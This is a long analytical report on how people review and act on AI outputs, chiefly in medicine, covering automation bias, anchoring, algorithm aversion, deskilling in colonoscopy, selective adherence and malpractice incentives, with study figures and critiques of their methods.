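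When an AI suggested the correct category for a mammogram, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists chose that category 79.7%, 81.3% and 82.3% of the time, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. When the AI suggested a wrong category, they chose the correct one 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% of the time. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience. Dratsch, who led the study, had expected wrong suggestions to mislead beginners but was surprised that they also affected very experienced radiologists.

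Very experienced readers caught wrong suggestions at more than twice the rate of inexperienced readers. A hospital could not have seen this difference by observing them only with correct suggestions, because the groups were then less than three percentage points apart. Experience also helped when the system suggested categories that were too high. On the team's measure of bias toward following those suggestions, inexperienced readers scored 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4, and very experienced readers 1.2.

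These numbers are a poor guide to what would happen in a real clinic. The system was simulated, so its errors may not resemble a real model's. It was also wrong on 30% of the main set, and readers might catch even fewer errors from a model that is seldom wrong. The readers had a suggestion for every image, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 they would have misjudged alone. The very experienced group had only five members, who together made 60 decisions on wrong suggestions.

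A real AI system can improve screening even if radiologists are vulnerable to its errors. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method of two radiologists. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues, who measured what happens when an output is wrong, because the trial measured results over all outputs, most of which were presumably right.

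In another reader study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the system failed to mark a cancer. Readers also looked at these images less closely. They may find it harder to overrule a missing mark than a wrong one, because a missing mark gives them nothing to disagree with.

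### Beginners and professionals

*Automation Bias in Mammography* had no unaided readings for comparison, but in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 of 30 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

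The three groups were equally good at dismissing these scans when they read them alone. They differed in whether the AI changed their minds, so unaided accuracy would have been a poor guide to who should work with it. But there were only nine readers, so two or three suggestible beginners could account for most of the difference.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) compared how 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers read X-rays of arms and hands. Each participant judged three examinations, chosen at random from 21, before and after seeing the AI's heatmap and verdict. The team deliberately used a model that had done well in the laboratory but did badly on hospital images, getting only 12 of the 21 examinations right.

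When the model was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4%, while the qualified radiographers' fell less than half as much, from 68.6% to 64.3%. When it was right, both groups improved by similar amounts, the students by 13.0 points and the radiographers by 14.7. Students said the model's verdict changed their minds 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the radiographers.

The professionals may have resisted partly because the model's errors were easy for people to see. Before any AI feedback, participants were right more often on the examinations that the model got wrong (62.3%) than on those it got right (49.2%). Human review is more useful when people and the model make different mistakes, as they tended to here. The professionals and the model were each right about 57% of the time alone, and the professionals were right about 65% of the time after seeing the model's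 output.

The difference between students and professionals was not statistically significant under any condition, and the figures for wrong outputs are based on 53 student decisions and 39 professional ones. More than two in five participants used a mobile phone, which is not how hospitals normally read X-rays.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports an even sharper contrast. Each of its 21 participants decided whether to refer four children for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, they had a suggestion from software that highlights relevant behaviour in the notes. When the suggestion was wrong, both groups remained confident, but trainees never made the right decision, while clinicians who had finished their medical training made it two thirds of the time.

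But "never" means none of four decisions, and "two thirds" means four of six. If training made no difference, all four right answers would still come from trained clinicians about 7% of the time. One of the two cases was also flawed, because the notes accidentally revealed that the child had autism. The software suggested that he did not. Even so, only two of the six clinicians who saw both the notes and the suggestion made the right decision. This may be the study's most worrying result, although three of the six who saw the same notes without the suggestion were also wrong.

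The table compares the three studies. The fifth column gives each group's ratio of catch rate to false-override rate (*c*/*f*), and the last column gives the break-even ratio for that experiment.

| Study and users | Right decisions when output is right | Right decisions when output is wrong | Decisions on wrong outputs | *c*/*f* | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 132 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
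| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 132 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 60 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Rainey and colleagues: students | 57.3% | 49.4% | 53 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Qualified radiographers | 65.2% | 64.3% | 39 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*: trainees | 68.8% | 0% | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Trained clinicians | 56.3% | 66.7% | 6 | 1.5 | 3.2 |

In each study the more experienced users have the higher ratio. Only the very experienced radiologists and the qualified radiographers reach the level they needed, and the radiologists barely do. They would average 71% right on the 40 mammograms, compared with 70% for the suggestions alone. These models were also unusually inaccurate. If the users' rates stayed the same, the radiologists would no longer improve on a model more than 72% accurate, nor the radiographers on one above 65%. Experience therefore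 protected these users from some errors, but not enough to justify having them review every output of a good model.

Experts can also fail to use good advice, as Küper's dermatologists did. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning, while physicians with access to it scored 76% and those without it 74%. A hospital that selects its most sceptical specialists to review a strong model may end up with unused good advice instead of automation bias.

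### When the user supplies the input

In the studies discussed so far, users had no influence on the output they received. In ultrasound, the person who judges the output also produces the image it is based on. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025) asked 20 operators in Copenhagen to scan the same five patients, one of whom had cancer. Eight were final-year medical students, three were junior ear, nose and throat doctors, and nine were senior ones who used ultrasound every week. Each operator froze the image that best showed the nodule, and S-Detect, a program built into the machine, labelled the nodule "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant".

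The program was right 71.3% of the time on average, but its accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, even though the model and the patients were the same. Edström and colleagues conclude that the operator had a substantial effect on the AI's diagnosis.

That conclusion holds for individual scans, since different images of one nodule produced different labels, but it doesn't show that some operators reliably get better outputs. With five patients each, a single label changes an operator's score by 20 points. If every operator had the same chance of a right label on a given patient, equal to the program's average for that patient, about one operator in 26 would still score 40% and one in 13 would score 100%, or roughly one of each among 20 operators. Expertise didn't explain the differences either. Expert assessors rated the senior doctors' scanning at 4.3 out of 5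 and the students' at 2.6, yet the program was right 72.2% of the time for the senior doctors and 74.4% for the students.

The average accuracy also doesn't show where S-Detect failed. The program recognised the one malignant nodule on only 15% of scans. A program that called every nodule benign would have been right 80% of the time with these patients, more often than S-Detect was, but it would be useless because it would never detect cancer. An operator who knew only the overall accuracy would not know how little a "possibly benign" label meant for the patient with the malignant nodule.

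Operators could revise their assessment after seeing the label, and the team used the assessment to work out whether they would recommend a biopsy. The revisions changed the recommendation in 11 of 90 cases, and 7 of those changes were for the worse. Students made seven of the 11 changes, junior doctors three and senior doctors one, which fits the pattern that more experienced people are harder to sway.

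Some of the harm may have come from correct outputs. The program predicts whether a nodule is cancerous, while the operator has to decide whether it is suspicious enough to biopsy. The experts who set the standard wanted a biopsy for three of the four benign nodules. An operator who correctly planned a biopsy but dropped the plan after seeing a correct "possibly benign" label would have made a mistake. Avoiding this takes model knowledge, in particular knowing that the program predicts whether a nodule is cancerous, not whether it needs a biopsy.

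### Lay users

People without medical training have less knowledge against which to check an AI's medical advice. A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* by researchers at MIT and elsewhere tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians in two experiments on diagnosing skin disease. AI assistance generally improved accuracy in both groups. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the lay users tended to trust the AI's advice even when it was wrong, while the clinicians were more likely to recognise its mistakes.

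HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes experiments in which users saw a prediction with a confidence level, either alone or with similar images, a heatmap, or a plain-language explanation from a language model. Lay users judged whether moles were cancerous. The value of each kind of explanation depended on how much the user knew, which makes sense because checking an explanation takes some of the knowledge that lay users lack. The lay people and the physicians took part in separate experiments, so the gap between them is less certain than it would be if they had been compared directly.

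Advice can make lay users much more accurate and still leave most of them wrong. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) describes a randomised study in which people tried to identify skin conditions from photographs. Those who used an AI tool were right 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% of those who searched the web. A third group used the same kind of interface, with a panel of dermatologists in place of the AI, and was right 36.2% of the time. The AI tool did not improve people's understanding of what to do next, which may matter more to a patient than the name of the condition.

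The Oxford study that Robert Wachter cited in the dispute over autonomous AI shows how information gets lost between a capable model and a member of the public. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever sources they normally would.

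Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the people without a model.

The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions. Many users left out details that the model needed. But the models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations, about twice as often as users named one in their final answers. Users often received the right suggestion alongside wrong ones and did not pick it out. More of the loss therefore occurred after the model had produced a useful output than before, so a model that asks better questions would fix only part of the problem.

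Emanuel and Baker-Butler's objection to the scripted symptoms mainly concerns what users tell the model. It does less to explain why users failed to recognise a correct answer on the screen. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well present fewer distracting possibilities.

### What the Allegheny call screeners knew

Experienced staff can do considerably better when they have their own information about the case. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of suspected child abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on county records, that estimates the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. For a time, a technical fault gave the model that calculates the score some wrong inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low.

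De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment, comparing the scores screeners saw with scores recalculated from the correct inputs. The screeners had changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were paying attention to it. Yet they were less likely to follow a score when it was miscalculated, even among the highest scores, where departing from the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

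The screeners did not know about the fault, but they had other ways to judge the risk. They had heard the caller's allegation, which the model did not use, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records. If a family had many earlier reports and a low score, or few reports and a high score, a screener could notice the mismatch without understanding the model.

A radiologist reading a mammogram has much less of this protection, because the model analysed the same image. The very experienced readers in the aneurysm study show that independent information isn't always necessary. Still, someone who has only the model's input must trust their own judgement over the model's output, while a screener can point to a fact missing from the model's input, which probably also makes it easier to persuade a supervisor.

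The Allegheny result applies only to scores that differ from what the model should have calculated. The model could also process every input correctly and still misjudge a family, perhaps because its records overrepresent people who use public services. The study doesn't show that screeners catch such mistakes. It also wasn't a laboratory test with known right answers, since nobody can say for certain which screened-out reports needed an investigation.

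### Does technical expertise help?

An organisation might hope that people who understand machine learning judge a model's output better than people who know only the field of the decision. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists using SHAP, a popular tool that estimates how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. The participants explored a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, then answered ten questions about the model and its explanations.

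The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%. Chance could easily explain this gap, because the groups were small and individual scores varied widely, but the result doesn't support the idea that the experts would be clearly better. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 on a 7-point scale, on average.

Novices and experts went wrong in different ways. Novices studied the charts closely and tended to treat them as the truth. One recalled from an earlier chart that men were more likely to survive than women, when the opposite was true, and used this to confirm an individual prediction. Experts began with their own ideas about the data, skimmed the charts and often preferred to write their own code. Several blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model, and only two of the 12 correctly told these sources apart. An expert who wrongly blames SHAP may discard an explanation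 that reveals a fault in the model.

Naqvi and colleagues suggest combining novices, who would explore widely, with experts, who would question the outputs, but they did not test such teams. They also did not randomly assign participants right and wrong outputs, so their study can't show how often either group catches wrong ones. The "experts" were young, since all 23 participants were between 21 and 30, and were distinguished from the novices mainly by a test of AI literacy.

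The team's trouble with this test may be as useful to an employer as the main result. In a first round of recruitment, 400 people scored highly on it, but in interviews most turned out to know far less than their scores suggested and to be using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded the round and recruited again through universities, industry groups and people they trusted. They also dropped a questionnaire on which almost everybody rated their own AI skills highly. An online certificate in AI literacy would be equally weak evidence that someone can supervise a model.

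Technical knowledge surely helps with some errors. For example, an analyst who notices that a database field has changed format can explain a whole batch of absurd scores. But that is knowledge of the model, whereas Naqvi and colleagues tested something closer to a general ability to read explanations.

### Whether expertise lasts

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for deskilling because doctors use AI that marks possible polyps on the screen, and hospitals already monitor the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer. If the AI misses a growth, the doctor has to find it unaided, so doctors who lost their unaided skill would catch fewer of the growths the AI misses.

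*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

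This is a large drop for such a short time, but it may have other explanations. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and they had no comparison group of doctors who worked without it over the same months. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from the earlier ones, for instance if doctors preferred to use AI where they expected to find something. Workload or staffing may also have changed. The researchers accounted for age and sex, but these cover only some of the differences.

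Sánchez, who searched the literature up to August 2026, bases the claim about lost skill in colonoscopy on this study alone. He treats such before-and-after comparisons as a signal that calls for further research, and concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. A convincing replication would have doctors start using AI at randomly chosen times and test them without it at regular intervals, including after a period of unaided work, to show whether and how quickly any lost skill returns.

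Even if the whole drop was real, the AI might still be worth using. Sánchez reports two randomised trials in which similar systems raised detection while they were running, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. If a department's detection rate rose 9 points with the AI on and fell 6 points with it off, its overall rate would be higher than before as long as it used the AI in more than 40% of examinations. This comparison is rough, because the trials took place in other hospitals with different starting rates, and much of the gain in the first trial came from small growths. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients developed cancer.

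The average is also a poor guide to how well doctors do when the system fails. A department that uses AI in every examination has no reason to notice that its doctors find less without it until there is an outage or a faulty update. It could check by having each doctor do some examinations with the AI switched off and tracking the detection rate over time. Patients might lose the benefit of the AI in those examinations, so a careful department would do only a few or have a second doctor watch with the AI on.

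## Biases in decisions taken from an output

Users who have kept their skills can still make bad decisions based on a model's output. The cause is often a habit that works well most of the time, such as checking a reliable source less often or refusing to change one's mind over a single bad result. Such a habit becomes a bias when it repeatedly leads to wrong decisions that the user could have avoided. An organisation needs to know which bias its users have, because those who accept too many outputs need the opposite correction from those who reject too many.

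### Automation bias

A nurse who calls the emergency team to a stable patient only because the model's score is high has acted on a wrong output, which is a commission error. If the score stays low and she therefore misses that a patient is getting worse, she has made an omission error, which means missing something because the system did not flag it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which faulty decision-support systems made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

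Both errors can come from checking a reliable source less often, which is usually a sensible way to save time. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and the user catches 40% of wrong outputs. If the model is right 80% of the time, she finds one error for about every two hours of checking. At 92% accuracy it takes her about five hours, and at 99% nearly 42 hours, so anyone with other duties would be tempted to check less.

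A missed error does as much harm to the patient when errors are rare as when they are common. When errors are rare, the user gets little practice in recognising them, and a long run of right outputs can feel like evidence that the next one is right. A model that is right 99% of the time has about a 74% chance of producing 30 right outputs in a row. Such a run is a good reason to think well of the model, but it does not help the user work out which patient the model will get wrong. A careful user who cuts back on checking would still check the unusual cases, but a busy one may check every case more quickly.

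How fast checking declines in practice probably depends on the work. Rosbach and colleagues report that researchers mainly link automation bias to people doing several tasks at once, but have also found it in people doing only one, perhaps because some outputs are hard to verify.

An organisation that records users' first judgements can find commission errors fairly easily by counting the correct judgements that users abandoned for wrong outputs. Omission errors are harder to find because a log of overrides contains only cases where there was an output to override. At the hospital with the paging model, patients who deteriorate with scores below the threshold would not appear in such a log. The hospital would have to identify patients who deteriorated without an alert and check whether staff noticed them later than they noticed similar patients before the system arrived. If staff noticed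 them just as early, the model missed those patients but caused no omission errors.

### Anchoring

An output can also mislead users who don't fully accept it. Anchoring occurs when the first value a person sees, here the model's, pulls their own judgement towards it. Rosbach and colleagues measured both anchoring and complete reversals of judgement among 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test may miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

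The experts first judged the images alone and then, two weeks later, judged the same images with estimates from a real AI model, which was very accurate on about half of them. In each round, they had a ten-second time limit on half of the images. The AI reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

To count reversals, the team treated an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert moved to the other side of 25% to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a wrong judgement and 38 (7% of all assisted estimates) replaced a right one with a wrong one. The experts' estimates still came closer to the truth on average.

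The 7% figure is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so when the AI was wrong, the experts followed it more than 7% of the time. But some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks even without the AI. The experiment can't separate these changes from the AI's effect, because no expert judged the images a second time without it.

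Time pressure did not make reversals more frequent. There were 19 in 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it. The mistaken estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it, and the team concludes that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But with so few cases and such varied errors, chance could easily produce a gap this large.

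The evidence on anchoring is stronger because it uses nearly every estimate, not just the reversals. The team modelled the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × output

A user with a *w* of 0 ignores the output, and one with a *w* of 1 adopts it. If a pathologist's own estimate is 20%, the AI's is 40% and *w* is 0.44, her final estimate is 0.56 × 20 + 0.44 × 40, or 28.8%. She has rejected the AI's figure and may feel that she has kept her own judgement, but her estimate is now above the 25% line. If the true figure is 20%, the laboratory may now run a test on a sample unsuitable for it.

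The 0.44 is the weight the team found for the AI's estimate, compared with 0.55 for the expert's own. (They fitted the two weights separately, so they need not add up to 1.) The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, which would move the final estimate in the example from 28.2% to 29.6%. A separate measure of reliance also rose under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54, and that increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

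These weights don't prove that the experts were biased. Averaging two estimates is a good way to reduce error when the mistakes are independent and neither source consistently errs in one direction. The best weight for the output is then

*w* = (user's error)² / [(user's error)² + (model's error)²]

where "error" is the typical size of each one's mistakes. If the user and the model err by equal amounts, *w* should be 0.5. If the model's typical error is twice the user's, it should be 0.2, and if it is half the user's, 0.8. A weight of 0.44 is therefore reasonable for a model about as accurate as its users.

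A sign of bias would be that users still give an output a lot of weight when they have reason to doubt it. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts still moved towards the AI's estimate, though less strongly, when it was further from the truth than their own. The experts could not know for certain which estimates these were, so even an ideal user would have moved towards some of them. But the screen showed which cells the model had detected, so the experts had some chance of spotting a bad count. The result therefore suggests a bias but does not show how large it was.

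Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, while those who were more confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more. The AI also raised their average confidence from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale. A department that asks staff how confident they are after seeing the output may therefore be measuring agreement with the model rather than independent judgement.

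People differ in when they consider a model's output. In interviews reported in *Nothing works without the doctor*, one physician said that a risk prediction "immediately gives me a direction in which I think". Many others preferred to complete their own assessment first and then use the system to question it.

An organisation that records the user's first estimate, the model's output and the user's final estimate can calculate *w* for each case by dividing the user's shift by the gap between the first estimate and the output. For the pathologist above, this is 8.8 / 20, or 0.44. The organisation can then check whether *w* is lower on the kinds of case where the model often errs. Most anchoring doesn't show up in records that contain only a yes or no, because the answer changes only when the user's estimate crosses the threshold.

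### Failure to learn from outcomes

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether users correct these mistakes once they see the results, in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

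The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct ratings were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

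The table gives the average physician's experience with each group of 30 patients. The numbers of recoveries are the expected numbers, based on the rates the researchers set.

| Experiment and label | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment | Physicians' rating | Right rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "highly sensitive" | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 69.5 | 50 |
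| 1, "less sensitive" | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2, "highly sensitive" | 23.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, "less sensitive" | 11.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 | 47.2 | 0 |

The first row shows how following an output can hide the evidence against it. The physicians treated almost everyone with the "highly sensitive" label, so they saw only about three untreated patients in that group, too few to judge what the drug added. Ignoring one or two surprising outcomes is sensible when outcomes depend partly on luck, and a physician who changed her mind over three patients would often be wrong.

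In the last row, the average physician saw 11 treated and 19 untreated patients recover at the same rate, yet rated the useless drug at 47. Lack of evidence doesn't explain this rating, because luck would have made the drug look helpful to some physicians and harmful to others without raising the average that far. The physicians may have counted successes after treatment instead of comparing treated patients with untreated ones. They saw about twice as many such successes in the "highly sensitive" group because they had treated twice as many patients there, which would have made the label look accurate.

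The mistake would have harmed patients in the first experiment, where the drug worked. The average physician withheld it from 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients, which prevented between six and seven recoveries. In the "highly sensitive" group, withholding the drug prevented fewer than two.

Vinas and colleagues consider a more charitable explanation. Physicians learn to follow established protocols, they knew nothing about the invented disease, and they may have assumed that somebody had already validated the AI. These are good reasons to follow the labels at first, but a weaker defence of the final ratings, because by then the physicians had observed 60 patients and were being asked about the drug's effect.

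The results may not carry over directly to a clinic, where doctors know much more about their patients. The participants were also online volunteers who described themselves as doctors. No group saw the same patients without labels or with labels from a human expert, so the experiments can't show how much the AI itself mattered. The same team found a similar pattern among lay people in an earlier study that didn't present the labels as an AI's work, which suggests that any official-looking label might have the same effect.

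The team asked physicians to rate the AI's reliability only in the first experiment. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5, but the ratings did not predict how often the physicians gave the drug. A survey of trust would therefore not have identified the physicians who followed the labels most closely.

A benefits office can misjudge a model if its caseworkers investigate only the claims that the model flags. If they find fraud in 10% of those claims, the model may look useful even if they would have found fraud in 10% of the others. Records that contain outcomes almost only for cases in which users followed the output are a warning sign. To learn whether the flag helps identify fraud, the office also needs to investigate some unflagged claims.

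### Algorithm aversion and unused advice

Some users make the opposite mistake and reject a model that performs better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their experiments, participants chose whether to use a statistical model's forecasts or a human's to predict outcomes such as business students' performance, and could earn money for accuracy. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster.

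Losing trust in a model after an error can be reasonable. An absurd score may alert a caseworker to a broken data feed that will also corrupt later scores. But losing trust is a mistake when the error is an ordinary one and the alternative is worse. Suppose a model is right 92% of the time and its user, working alone, is right 75% of the time. If she stops using it after a bad case, she will make 25 errors per 100 cases instead of 8.

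How much a single error reduces trust may depend on its kind and timing. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security threats or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images. In most groups, the AI raised one false alarm, either mild or severe, which came first, last or at a random point. The other groups saw no errors.

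Average trust, on a five-point scale, was lowest when a severe error came last (2.72), compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. In the military setting, a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error, but in the social media setting the groups did not differ significantly. Some participants whose AI failed on the first image said they changed their minds as it got the rest right.

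A classifier that is right 92% of the time is more likely to make one error in 14 images than any other number, so these participants saw nothing unusual. The order of the images should not have affected their view of the classifier's accuracy. But they rated their trust immediately after the last image, when an error on that image would still have been fresh in their minds, and the study can't show whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. It also covers only false alarms and measured trust, not reliance. Freel and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure.

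An organisation can check for aversion to a model by comparing how often users override it before and after a widely known error. If overrides increase only in cases like the one that went wrong, users have probably learned something about the model. If overrides increase in all kinds of cases, and many of the rejected outputs are right, users are overreacting.

People also underuse good advice when nothing has reduced their trust in it. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second and judged its direction. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and its confidence, and could revise their own answer. After each trial they learned the true direction. Everyone worked with seven advisers, which differed in accuracy, average confidence and how well their confidence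 predicted whether they were right.

In the first of two experiments, advice raised average accuracy from 42% to 51%. On average, participants moved 36% of the way towards the adviser's answer, giving the advice a weight of 0.36, compared with the pathologists' 0.44. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants, so their advice deserved a weight of about 0.5.

The participants lost most with the best adviser, which was right 20 percentage points more often than they were. Its advice raised their accuracy by 16 points, but they still ended 6 points below the adviser, so they would have done better by copying every answer. Zonca and colleagues calculated that the best possible use of the information on each trial would have added another 12 points to the participants' results, more than copying would have, because even a weaker judge sometimes has useful information.

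Participants gave more weight to accurate advisers, but also to advisers with high average confidence, whether or not these were more accurate. In the second experiment, participants were told beforehand how accurate and confident they and each adviser were, but they still made poor use of the advice. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares this to admitting that an adviser knows more on average, "but not in this particular case".

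That thought is sometimes correct, as when a caseworker knows something about a family that the model's data doesn't include. The participants in this experiment had no such extra information, since they and the adviser judged the same dots. If a user makes this exception in most cases, the model's average accuracy no longer influences their decisions.

People underuse advice from other people in this way too. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, and another study in which they moved about 45% of the way towards an algorithm's advice. General practitioners assessing cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate. Many users who neglect a model may therefore prefer their own opinion to anyone else's, rather than dislike algorithms in particular, and information about the model's accuracy may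 do little to change that.

### Selective adherence

A user who follows the right share of outputs may still follow the wrong ones. Selective adherence means following an output when it fits a prior belief or stereotype and questioning it when it doesn't. This is sometimes good judgement. If a model predicts a very high risk of heart failure for a healthy-looking 20-year-old, a doctor should check the inputs more carefully than if it predicted the same for an 80-year-old with swollen legs. It does harm when the belief is a prejudice, or when the user checks only the outputs they dislike.

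Bias in how people act on a model's output can make decisions unfair even if the model treats everyone alike. Suppose a fraud model flags 100 innocent claimants in each of two ethnic groups. If caseworkers dismiss 40 of these flags in one group and 20 in the other, 60 innocent people in the first group and 80 in the second will face an investigation. An audit of the model alone would miss this difference because it comes from the caseworkers' decisions.

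The evidence that public officials do this is mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. The first, with 605 participants, tested whether people followed an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert, and found no sign that they did. The second, with 904 participants, also tested selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person it concerned, but again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

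The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and had no comparison group of civil servants tested before the scandal. Professional training could also explain the difference, or the earlier effect could be weaker than it looked.

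An organisation therefore can't assume that its staff do or don't have this bias. To check, it can compare catch rates and false-override rates between groups of people in cases with similar scores. An overall override rate would not reveal the bias, because too many overrides in one group can offset too few in the other.

### When disagreeing carries a personal risk

A user who believes an output is wrong may also follow it because disagreeing with it could harm them. They are responding to an incentive, not showing a bias. Their judgement may be sound, so teaching them about automation bias would not address the cause.

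Radiologists have a legal incentive to agree with AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which mock jurors considered malpractice suits against radiologists who had missed a diagnosis. When the AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in a case about a brain bleed, and 78.7% did in a case about lung cancer. Jurors were less likely to blame the radiologist for the same mistake when the AI had also found nothing. They also ruled against the radiologist less often if they had learned the AI's error rate, probably because they understood that many flags are false alarms.

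The jurors saw only cases in which the AI had turned out to be right. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses an AI finding may have to explain the decision in court, but will rarely hear again about a false alarm they correctly dismissed. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, which may make the evidence easy to find. It also cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than half named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

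Suppose a radiologist believes that only 2 in 100 flags of a certain kind are real. If she dismisses them all, she spares 98 patients an unnecessary scan but misses two cancers, either of which could lead to a lawsuit. If she orders a scan every time, her legal risk is much lower. Ordering the scans may be the right medical decision, because finding two cancers could well justify 98 unnecessary scans. The danger is that she bases her decision on her own legal risk and not the patients' interests. Michael Bernstein, who led the mock-juror research, worries about such "defensive medicine".

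The way a doctor uses the AI can also affect how jurors judge a mistake. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein and his colleagues found doctors could reduce their malpractice risk by double-checking AI results, if they have the time. A second check may also catch errors, but jurors' approval isn't evidence that it does. A department could adopt the practice for legal protection without learning whether it helps patients.

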